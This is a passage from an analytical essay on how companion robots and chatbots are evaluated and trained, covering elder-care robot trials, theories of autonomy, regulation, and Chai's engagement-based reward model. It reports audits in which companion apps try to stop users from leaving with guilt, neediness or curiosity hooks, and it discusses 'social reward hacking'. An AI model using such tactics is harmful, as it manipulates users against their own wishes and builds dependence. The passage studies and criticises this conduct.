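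Anger was also slightly higher with PARO than with usual care in weeks 1 and 5. Moyle and colleagues reviewed the videos and found that the anger was not directed at the seal. Some residents were annoyed because it had interrupted what they were doing, some because other residents kept handling it, and some because an assistant took it away. A resident angry at losing the seal presumably liked having it, so a higher anger score can reflect either dislike of the sessions or enjoyment of them.

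### Two measures of agitation

PARO reduced agitation in the video recordings but not in the staff ratings. These results could both be correct, because the video covers a 15-minute session and the staff ratings cover two weeks. A resident could be calmer while holding the robot without being calmer that night. Residents had three sessions a week, 45 minutes in total, so a large effect on the rest of the week would be surprising.

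The staff ratings may also have missed a real effect. Many staff left the form blank or incomplete, and Moyle and colleagues filled the gaps with each resident's last score, which makes a resident with a missing form appear unchanged. They report changes in the staff ratings for only 209 of the 415 residents, and those changes favored PARO, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The video ratings could be biased because coders could see whether a resident was holding a seal, and each coder worked on only one group. A coder who was quick to interpret an expression as pleasure would have raised the whole group's scores. Subtracting the score from before the session removes some of this bias, and the coders agreed closely when researchers compared their ratings. But neither safeguard would help if the coders expected a moving seal to cheer people up.

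### What the seal costs

In *The cost-effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal, to reduce agitation*, Mervin, Moyle and colleagues (2018) calculated that, over the trial, PARO sessions cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care and sessions with the disabled seal cost $37.26 more. That is $13.01 for each one-point reduction in staff-rated agitation with PARO and $12.85 with the disabled seal. The researchers concluded that the disabled seal was marginally better value and that both were cheap compared with group activities or sensory therapies.

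These ratios are too imprecise for the 16-cent difference between them to favor either PARO or the toy. They are calculated as if PARO reduced the score by about 3.9 points and the toy by about 2.9, but the trial found no statistically significant difference in staff-rated agitation between any of the groups. If PARO's true reduction was half a point, it cost about $100 per point.

Moyle and colleagues suggest that a care home with little money could use a soft toy, and that PARO should not replace time with staff. Walter's family could reasonably try an ordinary plush cat before paying for a robotic one, though they would still have to decide whether they can accept the deception of letting him believe it is his old cat. If he only glances at the toy and puts it down, the robotic cat might be worth its price, since the clearest effect of PARO's robotics was to hold attention.

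### A talking robot with people behind it

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) tested a small talking robot called BOCCO emo in a trial of 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. All had scored at least 6 on a three-question loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 12. Of these, 36 had the robot for four weeks, and the other 37 received nothing until the trial was over. The 68 people who finished had an average age of 82, and 64 of them were women.

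Loneliness fell by 3.7 points on the 20-item UCLA scale with the robot and by 0.6 points without it. The difference of 3.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.9) is about twice the average effect that Masi and colleagues found in randomized trials of loneliness programs. Scores on the WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire rose by 1.9 points out of 25 more with the robot than without it. That is 7.6 points on the usual scale from 0 to 100, with an interval from almost zero to about 15.

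Murayama and Takase detected no effect on depression, self-rated health, laughter, trust in other people, or how often people met or phoned friends and relatives. Participants had about 37 such contacts a month both before and after the trial. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a rise or fall of around seven contacts a month.

People wrote most of what BOCCO emo said in conversation. When a participant spoke to it, the robot sent a recording to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for it to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock. Relatives could also type messages on their phones for the robot to speak, and one 89-year-old was happy to have talked with her daughter and grandchildren this way. The robot delivered some scripted quizzes and reminders automatically. On average, participants exchanged messages through it 5.5 times a day.

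The trial therefore tested a robot together with a lot of human attention. Murayama and Takase think the results probably apply to robots that run on AI, because users of those robots describe similar experiences. But they report that participants found the conversations authentic because people had written them. In the two-week student trial by Li and colleagues, a chatbot did no better than a journal, while texting with a person reduced loneliness. A trial could separate the robot's effect from the operators' by having the same operators send the same messages through an ordinary speaker. The speaker would serve as a control for BOCCO emo, as the disabled seal did for PARO. Another group could receive the robot with a language model writing the replies.

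The human messages also make the result for contact harder to interpret. Murayama and Takase asked about meetings, phone calls, email and fax, so a participant might not have counted a message from her daughter that the robot read aloud. If Ruth's sister sent her a few lines through such a robot every evening, they would be in closer touch, but the questionnaire might show no change.

The control group received no visits, calls or quizzes, and everyone knew who had the robot. Staff from one of the companies that ran the service handed out the questionnaires when they installed and collected the robots, which may have encouraged polite answers. Murayama and Takase had planned for a difference of 7 points, based on an earlier PARO trial in New Zealand, and found less than half that. They suggest that Japanese participants may report loneliness less openly, and that people living at home have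 more varied social lives than care-home residents. Small early trials also tend to overestimate effects, which would explain the gap without cultural differences.

A 2026 follow-up, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, pools the original robot group with the control participants who received the robot later, 67 people in total. It examines which participants became less lonely, accounting for their prior social contact. This could help a developer decide whom to offer a robot. But the pooled data include no comparison group without a robot, and unusually lonely people often become less lonely anyway.

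### Pooling the studies

*Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combined 19 studies of social robots and loneliness, with 1,083 older participants in total. It counted robotic pets, humanoid robots and voice assistants such as Alexa as social robots. On average, loneliness fell by 0.59 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26 to 0.92), which the paper calls a large effect.

| Studies | Number | Average effect | Printed 95% interval |
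|---|---|---|---|
| With a control group | 8 | −0.878 | −1.71 to 0.042 |
| Without a control group | 11 | −0.403 | −0.639 to −0.167 |
| All | 19 | −0.590 | −0.919 to −0.261 |

The interval printed for the controlled studies contains an error. It includes zero, which would mean the result was not statistically significant, yet Mehrabi and Ghezelbash report a significant result (p = .042). Such an interval extends equally far on both sides of the average. The lower end is 0.83 below the average of −0.878, so the upper end should be about −0.05. Allowing for rounding, that matches the printed 0.042 if its minus sign is missing. The corrected interval barely excludes zero and is consistent with anything from a trivial effect to a very large one.

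Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that the controlled studies found a larger effect because better methods capture the benefits of robots more fully. The results don't support this, because the interval for the controlled studies contains the whole interval for the others. Masi and colleagues found the opposite pattern for loneliness programs in general, with the smallest effects in randomized trials. Effects also varied among the eight controlled studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, about one in five such studies would have a true effect of zero or worse.

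Mehrabi and Ghezelbash report that robots reduced loneliness more in hospitals than in people's homes, and more in Turkey and Japan than in the United States. The hospital and Turkish results come from the same study of 36 people, half of whom received a robotic cat. The Japanese result comes from a study without a control group, in which six nursing-home residents had a robot dog. A developer can't determine from these studies whether culture affects how well robots reduce loneliness.

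Small studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found the lopsided pattern that typically appears when this happens. They argue that a robot is unlikely to make people much lonelier, so they would expect few studies to show harm. That reasonably explains a lack of studies showing large harms, but it doesn't explain a shortage of small studies that found no effect.

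The Queensland trial of PARO didn't measure loneliness, so it is not among the 19 studies. It had about as many participants as the eight controlled studies combined, and it is the trial that most clearly separated the effects of a robot from those of a toy.

### Other reviews and newer studies

Other reviews also found mixed results. In *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, six of nine studies found a significant reduction in loneliness. Bergsträsser and colleagues found only four robot studies for their 2026 review. One tested a parrot-shaped robot that hatches from an egg and grows up, and its owners' loneliness scores differed significantly from those of a control group.

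Zhang and Qin, also in 2026, describe a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the robot group. They also describe a study of Hyodol, the South Korean doll. Some groups of users had lower loneliness and depression scores afterward, but the changes could have been due to chance. A 15-person study of a robot called LOVOT found improvements but had no control group.

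Better evidence may come from studies now under way. The University of Texas Medical Branch announced in October that it was recruiting older people to use ElliQ, the lamp-like robot, at home (UTMB, 2026).

### Where New York's 95% came from

The best-known result for any companion robot is probably from ElliQ in New York. The state's Office for the Aging began giving the robots to isolated older people in 2022 and planned to distribute 834. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) reported that the agency's acting director, Greg Olsen, claimed a 95% reduction in loneliness. Later that month, *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023) gave a different version of his claim, that 95% of users had reported a reduction in loneliness.

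Saying that 95% of users became less lonely is very different from saying that loneliness fell by 95%. Suppose 100 users start with a score of 50 on the UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80. If 95 of them improve by one point and the rest stay the same, 95% are less lonely, but the average falls only to 49.05. A 95% reduction, measured from the bottom of the scale, would lower the average to 21.5, far below the 31.5 that healthy older people averaged in the survey Masi and colleagues cite. Measured the same way, BOCCO emo reduced loneliness by about 15%.

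*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) is the published account of the program. It traces the claim to a New York sample of 107 people who had lived with ElliQ for at least 30 days, and also describes it as a 95% reduction. Some of the 107 also took part in a wider survey of ElliQ users across several programs, so New York's figure probably comes from the questions used in that survey.

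ElliQ itself delivered the wider survey to 278 users after at least 30 days, and 173 answered. Of those, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. The survey had no control group, and the published results include no loneliness scores from before the robot arrived. The question also covered only how people felt with the robot present, so someone could agree and still be as lonely overall as she was before ElliQ arrived.

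The company reports a higher figure from what appears to be the same survey. A post on the ElliQ blog, which also gives 278 users and 173 responses, claims that the robot reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents, about 28 more people than the 80% in the published account. The company may have counted a weaker answer as a yes. For example, Broadbent and colleagues' quality-of-life result rises from 74% to 90% if "somewhat better" is counted along with "better" and "very much better".

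The blog post also describes the respondents as "a randomized group of users." Selecting respondents at random can make a sample more representative, but it can't show what effect the robot had. An earlier survey on the ElliQ blog covered 40 users who had opted in, and none disagreed that the robot made them feel less alone.

People who answered the larger survey had used ElliQ on more days than those who didn't. Among those who answered, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with it. Counting the 105 people who didn't answer, the share would be 50% if none of them would have agreed and 87% if all of them would have. People who gave up on the robot within the first month weren't surveyed. Users may also have been reluctant to tell ElliQ itself that it hadn't helped.

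People who honestly report feeling better with a robot may have improved for other reasons. Fry describes Dorothy Elicati, 84, who had lost her husband ten months earlier and had lived with ElliQ for four months. She wondered whether she could have made it through those months without it. She may have needed it, but grief often eases over the first year anyway.

Several people involved have an interest in the result. Dor Skuler, who runs the company that makes ElliQ, is an author of the published account. Two of his coauthors, Elizabeth Broadbent and Murali Doraiswamy, were helping to develop the questionnaire, according to Duke Today's *Could AI-Powered Robot Companions Combat Human Loneliness* (2023). Broadbent and colleagues are nonetheless more cautious than the publicity, warning that nonresponse may have biased the survey and calling for randomized trials with validated scales. Without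 such a trial, the New York program shows that many people who keep an ElliQ like having it, but not how much it reduces loneliness.

### How the choice of outcome changes the verdict

A developer would reach different conclusions about each robot depending on the target.

| Target | PARO | BOCCO emo | ElliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Held attention better than the disabled seal | 5.5 exchanges a day | About 30 interactions a day |
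| Wellbeing, as people report it or observers see it | More pleasure than usual care, but no clear lead over the disabled seal | Less loneliness and a higher WHO-5 score than with nothing | 80% of respondents felt less lonely with it |
| Physiological markers | Fewer steps than usual care, for unclear reasons | Not measured | Not measured |
| Human connection | No more use of the seal to engage with others than with the disabled one | No detectable change in meetings and calls | 56% of respondents felt that it helped them connect |
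| Autonomy | Not measured | No change in how able people felt to manage their health, the nearest measure | Not measured |

PARO does best if the target is engagement. Moyle and colleagues defend engagement as a benefit for these residents, who otherwise spent most of their time sitting, lying down, sleeping or wandering aimlessly. For someone with so little to do, an object worth looking at may be good in itself. This argument would not apply to Ruth, who has a garden and a sister and would have less time for them if she spent an hour with a machine.

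ElliQ's interaction counts are even harder to interpret. Broadbent and colleagues explain that the robot starts conversations several times a day, which some users found annoying, and adjusts its suggestions to what each user has responded to before. They also treat frequent, varied and deep interaction as a sign of trust, but a robot that speaks first will have more interactions than one that waits, even if users trust it no more. Elicati complained to Fry that ElliQ interrupted her conversations with other people whenever someone said its name, and a developer who counted interactions could mistake those interruptions for success.

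BOCCO emo's results would satisfy a developer who wanted people to feel better, provided that the benefit continues without human operators. For a developer who wanted to increase contact with other people, the usual measures showed no gain, and Murayama and Takase don't separate the 5.5 daily exchanges into those with relatives and those with operators. A daughter's messages might bring her and her parent closer, or they might replace her calls.

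Trials can also measure broader outcomes. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* mentions an eight-week MIT Media Lab study of 70 older Americans, in which companion robots increased personal growth and self-acceptance as well as overall wellbeing. Personal growth and self-acceptance are closer to what flourishing theorists care about than pleasure or agitation are.

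Moyle and colleagues asked for residents' agreement before every session, so even in a care home they could have learned something about autonomy with little extra effort by counting refusals. Residents in the PARO group averaged 25.8 of 30 sessions, and those given a seal with its robotic functions turned off averaged 24.1, but the researchers don't report how many of the missed sessions were refusals. That count would have shown how often residents chose to do without the seal, including residents who couldn't have explained why.

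## Training toward autonomy, and who may set the target

Ruth opens her companion system herself every evening, so counting refusals would be a poor measure of her autonomy. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it means to direct one's own life, and whether Ruth's evenings with the system are part of a life she directs depends on the answer.

### Three accounts of autonomy and how to measure them

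Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. On Frankfurt's account, she acts freely when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account of autonomy and added that her approval of a desire must be her own, so it doesn't count if someone manipulated her into it.

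A developer could measure this kind of autonomy by asking Ruth, at a quiet moment, how much she wants to use the system and for what, and then comparing her answer with the log. If she wants to stop by ten but is still typing at midnight four nights a week, her considered wishes aren't controlling her use. A match is weaker evidence that they are, because she may have adjusted her intentions to fit her habits. She also isn't always right to disapprove of a desire. A woman who grew up believing that only weak people need company may disapprove of her own wish to phone a friend.

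Philosophers who defend relational autonomy, such as Catriona Mackenzie, Natalie Stoljar and Marina Oshana, look at a person's circumstances as well as her state of mind. People learn to form and defend their own judgments by dealing with others, and can lose that ability if everyone around them belittles them. Oshana goes further and holds that someone whose life is at another's mercy isn't autonomous, even if she is happy with the arrangement.

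To measure relational autonomy, a developer would ask whom Ruth consults about important decisions, whether anyone ever disagrees with her, and whether she could give up the system without losing her main source of support. The developer should also ask who else can change the system. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that Replika users reported something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play from the app. These users had no say in the change, even though they had chosen the relationship freely.

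Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, treats autonomy as a basic psychological need alongside competence and a sense of belonging. It defines autonomy as the feeling of acting willingly and not under pressure. Researchers measure this with questionnaires about how free people feel to choose what they do and how much of it they feel they have to do. Of the three measures, this is the easiest to collect. Under this definition, relying on someone needn't reduce autonomy, since people can do so willingly. The weakness of defining autonomy as a feeling is that people still feel free when a skilled manipulator is influencing them.

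The three measures can give conflicting results for the same person. Suppose Ruth feels free and uses the system as much as she means to, but has stopped discussing anything important with anyone else. She would score well on felt autonomy and on keeping to her intentions, but badly on the relational measure.

### Why doing what the user asks is not enough

A developer might train the system to do whatever Ruth asks, hoping to avoid these complications. Anderson and colleagues criticize current assistants for already treating autonomy this way, as "do what I say." They contrast this with supported agency, in which the user stays in control but the assistant can question her or point out trade-offs.

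Suppose Ruth asks the system in the afternoon to help her get to bed by eleven, then at one in the morning asks it to keep talking. If it follows the later request, it undermines the wish she endorses. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of service to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit.

A system that always obeys Ruth doesn't ensure the other kinds of autonomy either. If it never disagrees with her, she gets no practice in defending her judgments. And if she asks for the tenth time in an evening whether her sister is angry with her, it answers again, even though she may feel unable to stop asking.

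Ignoring Ruth's requests would be worse. Her requests are usually the best evidence of what she wants, and a system that asked her to reflect before giving her a recipe would be very irritating. The difference between what she asks for and what she wants matters mainly when she has told the system about a longer-term aim that conflicts with the request, or when she keeps making the same request and the answers never settle the matter.

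### Dependence and the feeling of being needed

Someone who depends on a companion system may use it against her own considered wishes, lose other sources of support, and feel that she has no choice. Craving is only one way this can happen. Knox and colleagues, whose paper proposes hypotheses for others to test, point out that relationships with AI companions have no natural end. Human relationships can end when people move away, fall out or die, but a chatbot can continue for as long as its company runs it.

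One Replika user said he knew that his companion was a program but still worried about what would happen to her when he could no longer talk to her. Other users have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. A user in this position might keep logging in out of duty after he has stopped enjoying it. On Frankfurt's account he might still be autonomous, because he approves of being someone who keeps his commitments. But his commitment depends on believing that the companion needs him, and a designer who encouraged that belief to keep him as a customer has manipulated him.

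Designers can give these relationships an ending. Knox and colleagues mention the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected Tamagotchi died, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and left home. A companion app could offer users a similarly happy way to part.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The clearest evidence that companion apps interfere with users' choices concerns a much smaller decision, when to end a chat. De Freitas and colleagues first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. They found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two other collections. The share exceeded half in the longest conversations, so an app that pressures people when they say goodbye will mostly affect its most engaged users.

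They then audited six of the most downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and announced that it was leaving. Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and recorded whether the companion tried to keep the user from leaving. Companions did so in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for mental wellness, produced no such replies.

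The audit does not show why the apps write what they do. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a model playing a possessive boyfriend may produce clingy messages because they fit the role. Knox and colleagues list training data, commercial incentives and rewards for engagement as separate possible causes of such traits. Whatever the cause, a company that profits from longer sessions has little reason to remove the behavior.

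To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five replies taken from the audit, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. That experiment used a slightly different neutral goodbye.

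| Jessie's reply | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after it | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

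All five replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The promise of one more thing to say was by far the most effective, although it kept them for less than an extra minute and a half. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, so it doesn't seem to require an established bond.

The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had stayed to send at least one more message, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, some of them reassuring Jessie as they would a hurt friend. People who stayed did not expect to enjoy the extra conversation any more than others did. People told that Jessie had one more thing to say were more curious, and the more forceful replies made people angry enough to answer back.

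The participants were paid and had to say goodbye when their time was up, so they may have cared less about leaving than someone who had their own reason to go. The study also covers only one farewell per participant, and someone who hears "one more thing" every night may soon learn to ignore it.

Even so, the results suggest that a system rewarded for messages or minutes would tend to learn the curiosity hook. Complaints and cancellations might not correct this, because people who read the hook rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to quit the app. A developer can check for the problem by having testers say goodbye and counting the replies that contain a question, a hook or an appeal. Flourish gave 200 replies without such tactics, which suggests that a system doesn't need them.

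### When the system changes the person who judges it

Talking to a companion AI for a year may change what a person wants. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that this undermines the usual way of aligning AI systems, in which developers find out what people want, train a system to provide it, and ask people whether it has. That procedure assumes that people's wants are stable and that the system doesn't influence them.

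They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence each other. They call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, a system uses flattery, closeness or guilt to change what users want or how they rate it, at the expense of their longer-term wellbeing. This can happen without the company or the system intending it.

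Suppose in January Ruth values an evening call with her sister at 8 and an evening chat with the AI at 5. By June, after months of chatting, she values the call at 4 and the chat at 7. Replacing a call with a chat is a loss of 3 by her January values and a gain of 3 by her June values. If the developer scores the system by what Ruth wants in June, the system can score well either by giving her what she already wanted or by leading her to want what it can supply.

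The four-week trial of warmer and colder models found a small shift of this kind in people's plans to seek AI companionship. Nobody knows how large such shifts become after a year.

Scoring the system by Ruth's January values would avoid rewarding it for changing them, but would also treat every change as a loss. She may value the calls less in June because she has realized her sister belittles her. Good friends also change what we want, and we are often grateful for it.

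### Whether reflection can settle the matter

One possible answer is to ask what Ruth would endorse on reflection. Kirk and colleagues want developers to help users notice patterns in the relationship that they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them." This standard allows for growth, because Ruth can approve of having changed, and it leaves the judgment to her.

The test would mean little unless Ruth knew what had happened and someone other than the system asked her. A researcher could show her that her calls have fallen from three hours a week to two, and that when she mentioned her sister, the system usually comforted her and rarely suggested phoning. After Ruth had gone two weeks without the system, the researcher could ask whether she wanted that pattern to continue.

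If Ruth is dismayed, the developer has learned something important, but it is harder to interpret her saying that she is content. The system has had months to influence the values she is reflecting with, and two weeks away may not undo that. Dworkin requires her reflection to be independent, but the developer can't apply that requirement without already knowing which influences were legitimate, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to determine.

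How the system influenced Ruth matters as well as her verdict. If it openly suggested gardening to her, gave its reasons and accepted her answer, it treated her much as a friend would. Her later contentment does little to excuse the system if it changed the subject whenever she mentioned her sister. A developer can check transcripts for such behavior without deciding which of Ruth's selves is the real one.

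### Steering a contented adult

Suppose the man who talks to his companion system every day and sees nobody passes all these tests. He knows how the system has affected him, nobody has manipulated him, and he still prefers his evenings as they are. A designer who thinks friendship is good for everyone might want to steer him toward human contact anyway. Steering him would be paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for his own good without his consent.

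In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may exercise power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. He thought people usually know their own circumstances better than anyone who would interfere, and that they need room to try different ways of living. A company that trains one system for millions of people knows very little about this man. If it is wrong about what is good for him, it is probably wrong about many other users too.

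Mill's principle still allows the system to raise the subject. He thought it acceptable to reason with a person, persuade him and even plead with him, as long as nobody compels him. So the system may ask the man whether he has thought of joining the walking group, as long as it drops the matter when he says no. Mill also held that we should warn someone who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, since he may not know the danger. By the same reasoning, the system may tell Ruth that she has been calling her sister less.

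Covert steering, by contrast, would be objectionable even if it left Ruth with more friends. A system rewarded for its users' human contact might learn to be slightly dull on Friday evenings, or to make people feel ashamed of staying in. Mill wrote mainly about compulsion, but his reasons apply here too, because Ruth can't argue with an influence she hasn't noticed.

A defender of steering can reply that no system is neutral. A system trained on approval already steers the man toward another evening at home, and he may be content only because he has adapted to having few alternatives. Both points are fair, and they justify the developer in removing the pressure to stay home, but not in secretly pressuring him to go out.

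Mill exempted children and people who need others to look after them. Walter's family may therefore decide much more for him than Ruth's family may decide for her.

### Letting users choose the role

Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by letting users decide how much guidance they want. A user would choose among three roles: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks them through with her, and a coach that challenges her.

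Suppose Ruth asks for help with a message telling her sister that she can't visit on Sunday. The concierge writes it. The collaborator asks what she wants her sister to understand and offers two drafts. The coach reminds her that she had hoped to visit every month and asks whether another day would work, then writes the message if she still wants it. Anderson and colleagues would require the coach to explain any challenge briefly, referring to Ruth's goals or to evidence. Ruth could overrule the coach or switch the AI to another role at any time.

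This arrangement would satisfy Mill better than covert steering, since Ruth consents to the challenge and can withdraw her consent. It also suits the contented man, who can choose the concierge and be left alone. But Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and framing still steer people. If nine users in ten never open the settings, whoever sets the default chooses the AI's role for those nine. A company could also discourage people from choosing the coach by labeling it "strict mode." Anderson and colleagues propose that someone audit these choices, which would reveal the steering but not stop it.

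Opting in also works least well for the people who may need it most. Someone who opens the app to escape her worries is unlikely to ask it to challenge her. And if Ruth picks the coach on Sunday morning but switches to the concierge at midnight on Tuesday because she wants to keep typing, the system follows her later choice. She could ask it to delay any switch until the next morning. The delay would respect her autonomy only if she had chosen it herself and could still close the app at once.

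The right role can also change during a conversation. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which users mentioned lost sleep and growing distress while the assistant kept collaborating enthusiastically. A system shouldn't need permission to slow down at that point, whatever role the user has picked.

Some default is unavoidable, so a developer should choose one that makes few assumptions about what is good for people. A companion with this default would let users leave, would not pretend to need them, and would openly mention other people when a user says she is lonely. Hedonists and objective list theorists could both accept that. Regularly encouraging users to see more people assumes more about what is good for them, and adults should get that encouragement only if they ask for it.

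### What companies say they optimize for

Companies now choose the defaults and mostly set the targets too. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success in favor of whether users did what they came to do. According to the same post, the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, though returning can also be a sign of dependence.

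In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to optimizing replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site," but the company decides which time counts as beneficial.

OpenAI has also begun to steer some users toward other people. According to Search Engine Journal, it changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to recognize emotional reliance, which the company defines as an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The model responds by encouraging contact with people offline and professional help, and OpenAI expects the same of future models. OpenAI does this openly, and targeting people who show signs of harm is easier to defend than steering everyone. But users did not opt in, and the model might respond the same way to a man who has no friends but is content.

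OpenAI reported that the update cut responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%, based on its own evaluations and reviews by clinicians. Those figures measure the model's responses, not whether users went on to see more people or felt more in control of their lives.

Anthropic comes closer to Frankfurt's account. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it herself. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. The standard is sensible, but the model has to apply it during a conversation, often with little evidence of what Ruth would endorse. There is also still the problem that talking to Claude may affect her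 answer.

### What California and China require

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), leaves the choice of training target almost entirely to companies and their users. It became law in October 2025 and requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

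The California Legislature (2025), in an analysis of SB 243, described the bill's purpose as addressing companion chatbots' "emotional manipulation risks." But the act doesn't limit what an operator may reward in training, and none of Jessie's five replies would violate it if an adult received them, though other consumer laws might apply.

China regulates what companion AI may aim to do. In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI interaction. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that they took effect on July 15. Article 10 forbids providers to make it a goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 8 prohibits catering to users so excessively that they become dependent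 and their real relationships suffer. Under Article 19, a provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave and may not prolong the conversation to obstruct her, which seems to rule out all of Jessie's manipulative replies.

Article 10 would be easy to evade, since a company that rewards its model for minutes of use can truthfully deny that dependence was its goal. Article 8 closes part of this gap by covering what the service does, although a regulator would still have to show that the service damaged someone's relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the fines for serious violations at about $1,500 to $15,000, rising to $30,000 where a violation harms someone's life or health. Those sums are trivial for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop providing the service.

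Before the measures took effect, Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were responding by winding down tools that let users create personalized companions. The measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors. Adults who were content with such companions may therefore have lost them even though the measures don't forbid them, which Mill would have counted as a drawback.

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the two countries using a draft of the Chinese measures. Xin describes American law as leaving the relationship to the user's choice and intervening only in extreme cases such as self-harm, and China as recognizing that users are vulnerable and building values into the design. The final texts largely fit that description, but the values go beyond the user's good. Article 8 of the Chinese measures also prohibits content that conflicts with core socialist values, and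 Article 11 requires training data to conform to them. A government that can stop companies from cultivating dependence can use the same power to decide what Ruth's companion may say about politics.

The scope of each law matters because most people who seek company from AI use a general assistant. California's definition includes any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, except bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it probably covers ChatGPT. China exempts work assistants and question-answering services unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that Ruth first uses for tomato advice and later confides in could therefore fall under the Chinese measures, even if nobody designed it as a companion.

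Neither law requires a developer to find out whether users keep their friends. China requires a safety assessment when a service launches and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, how old they are, and how the provider handles emergencies and complaints. It need not cover loneliness, contact with other people or users' own view of their reliance. California will require annual reports from July 2027, but only on suicide prevention, including how often operators refer users to crisis services.

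## Turning the chosen target into a reward

A developer who has chosen a target still has to express it as a number that training can raise. Two companies have described in detail how they did this for engagement.

### A reward built for engagement

On the app Chai, users chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted the app's chatbot to hold users' attention and bring them back. Paying people to rank replies would have been slow and expensive, so they labeled each reply by what the user did next. One label counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, and another if the user didn't ask for a different reply. They also tried the star ratings that the app requests for about 5% of replies.

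They trained a reward model on millions of labeled replies to estimate

*R*(*r*) = *P*(*y* | *r*, conversation so far)

where *r* is a candidate reply and *y* is the behavior that the label records, such as the user writing back. A score of 0.9 means that the model expects nine users in ten to write back. The chatbot wrote four candidates for each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

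A month-long experiment compared a chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot using none. According to the paper's abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, though the largest gain in the detailed results is about 54%. Retention, defined as the share of new users active on the thirtieth day after their first chat, rose by more than 30%.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
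|---|---|---|
| The user goes on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

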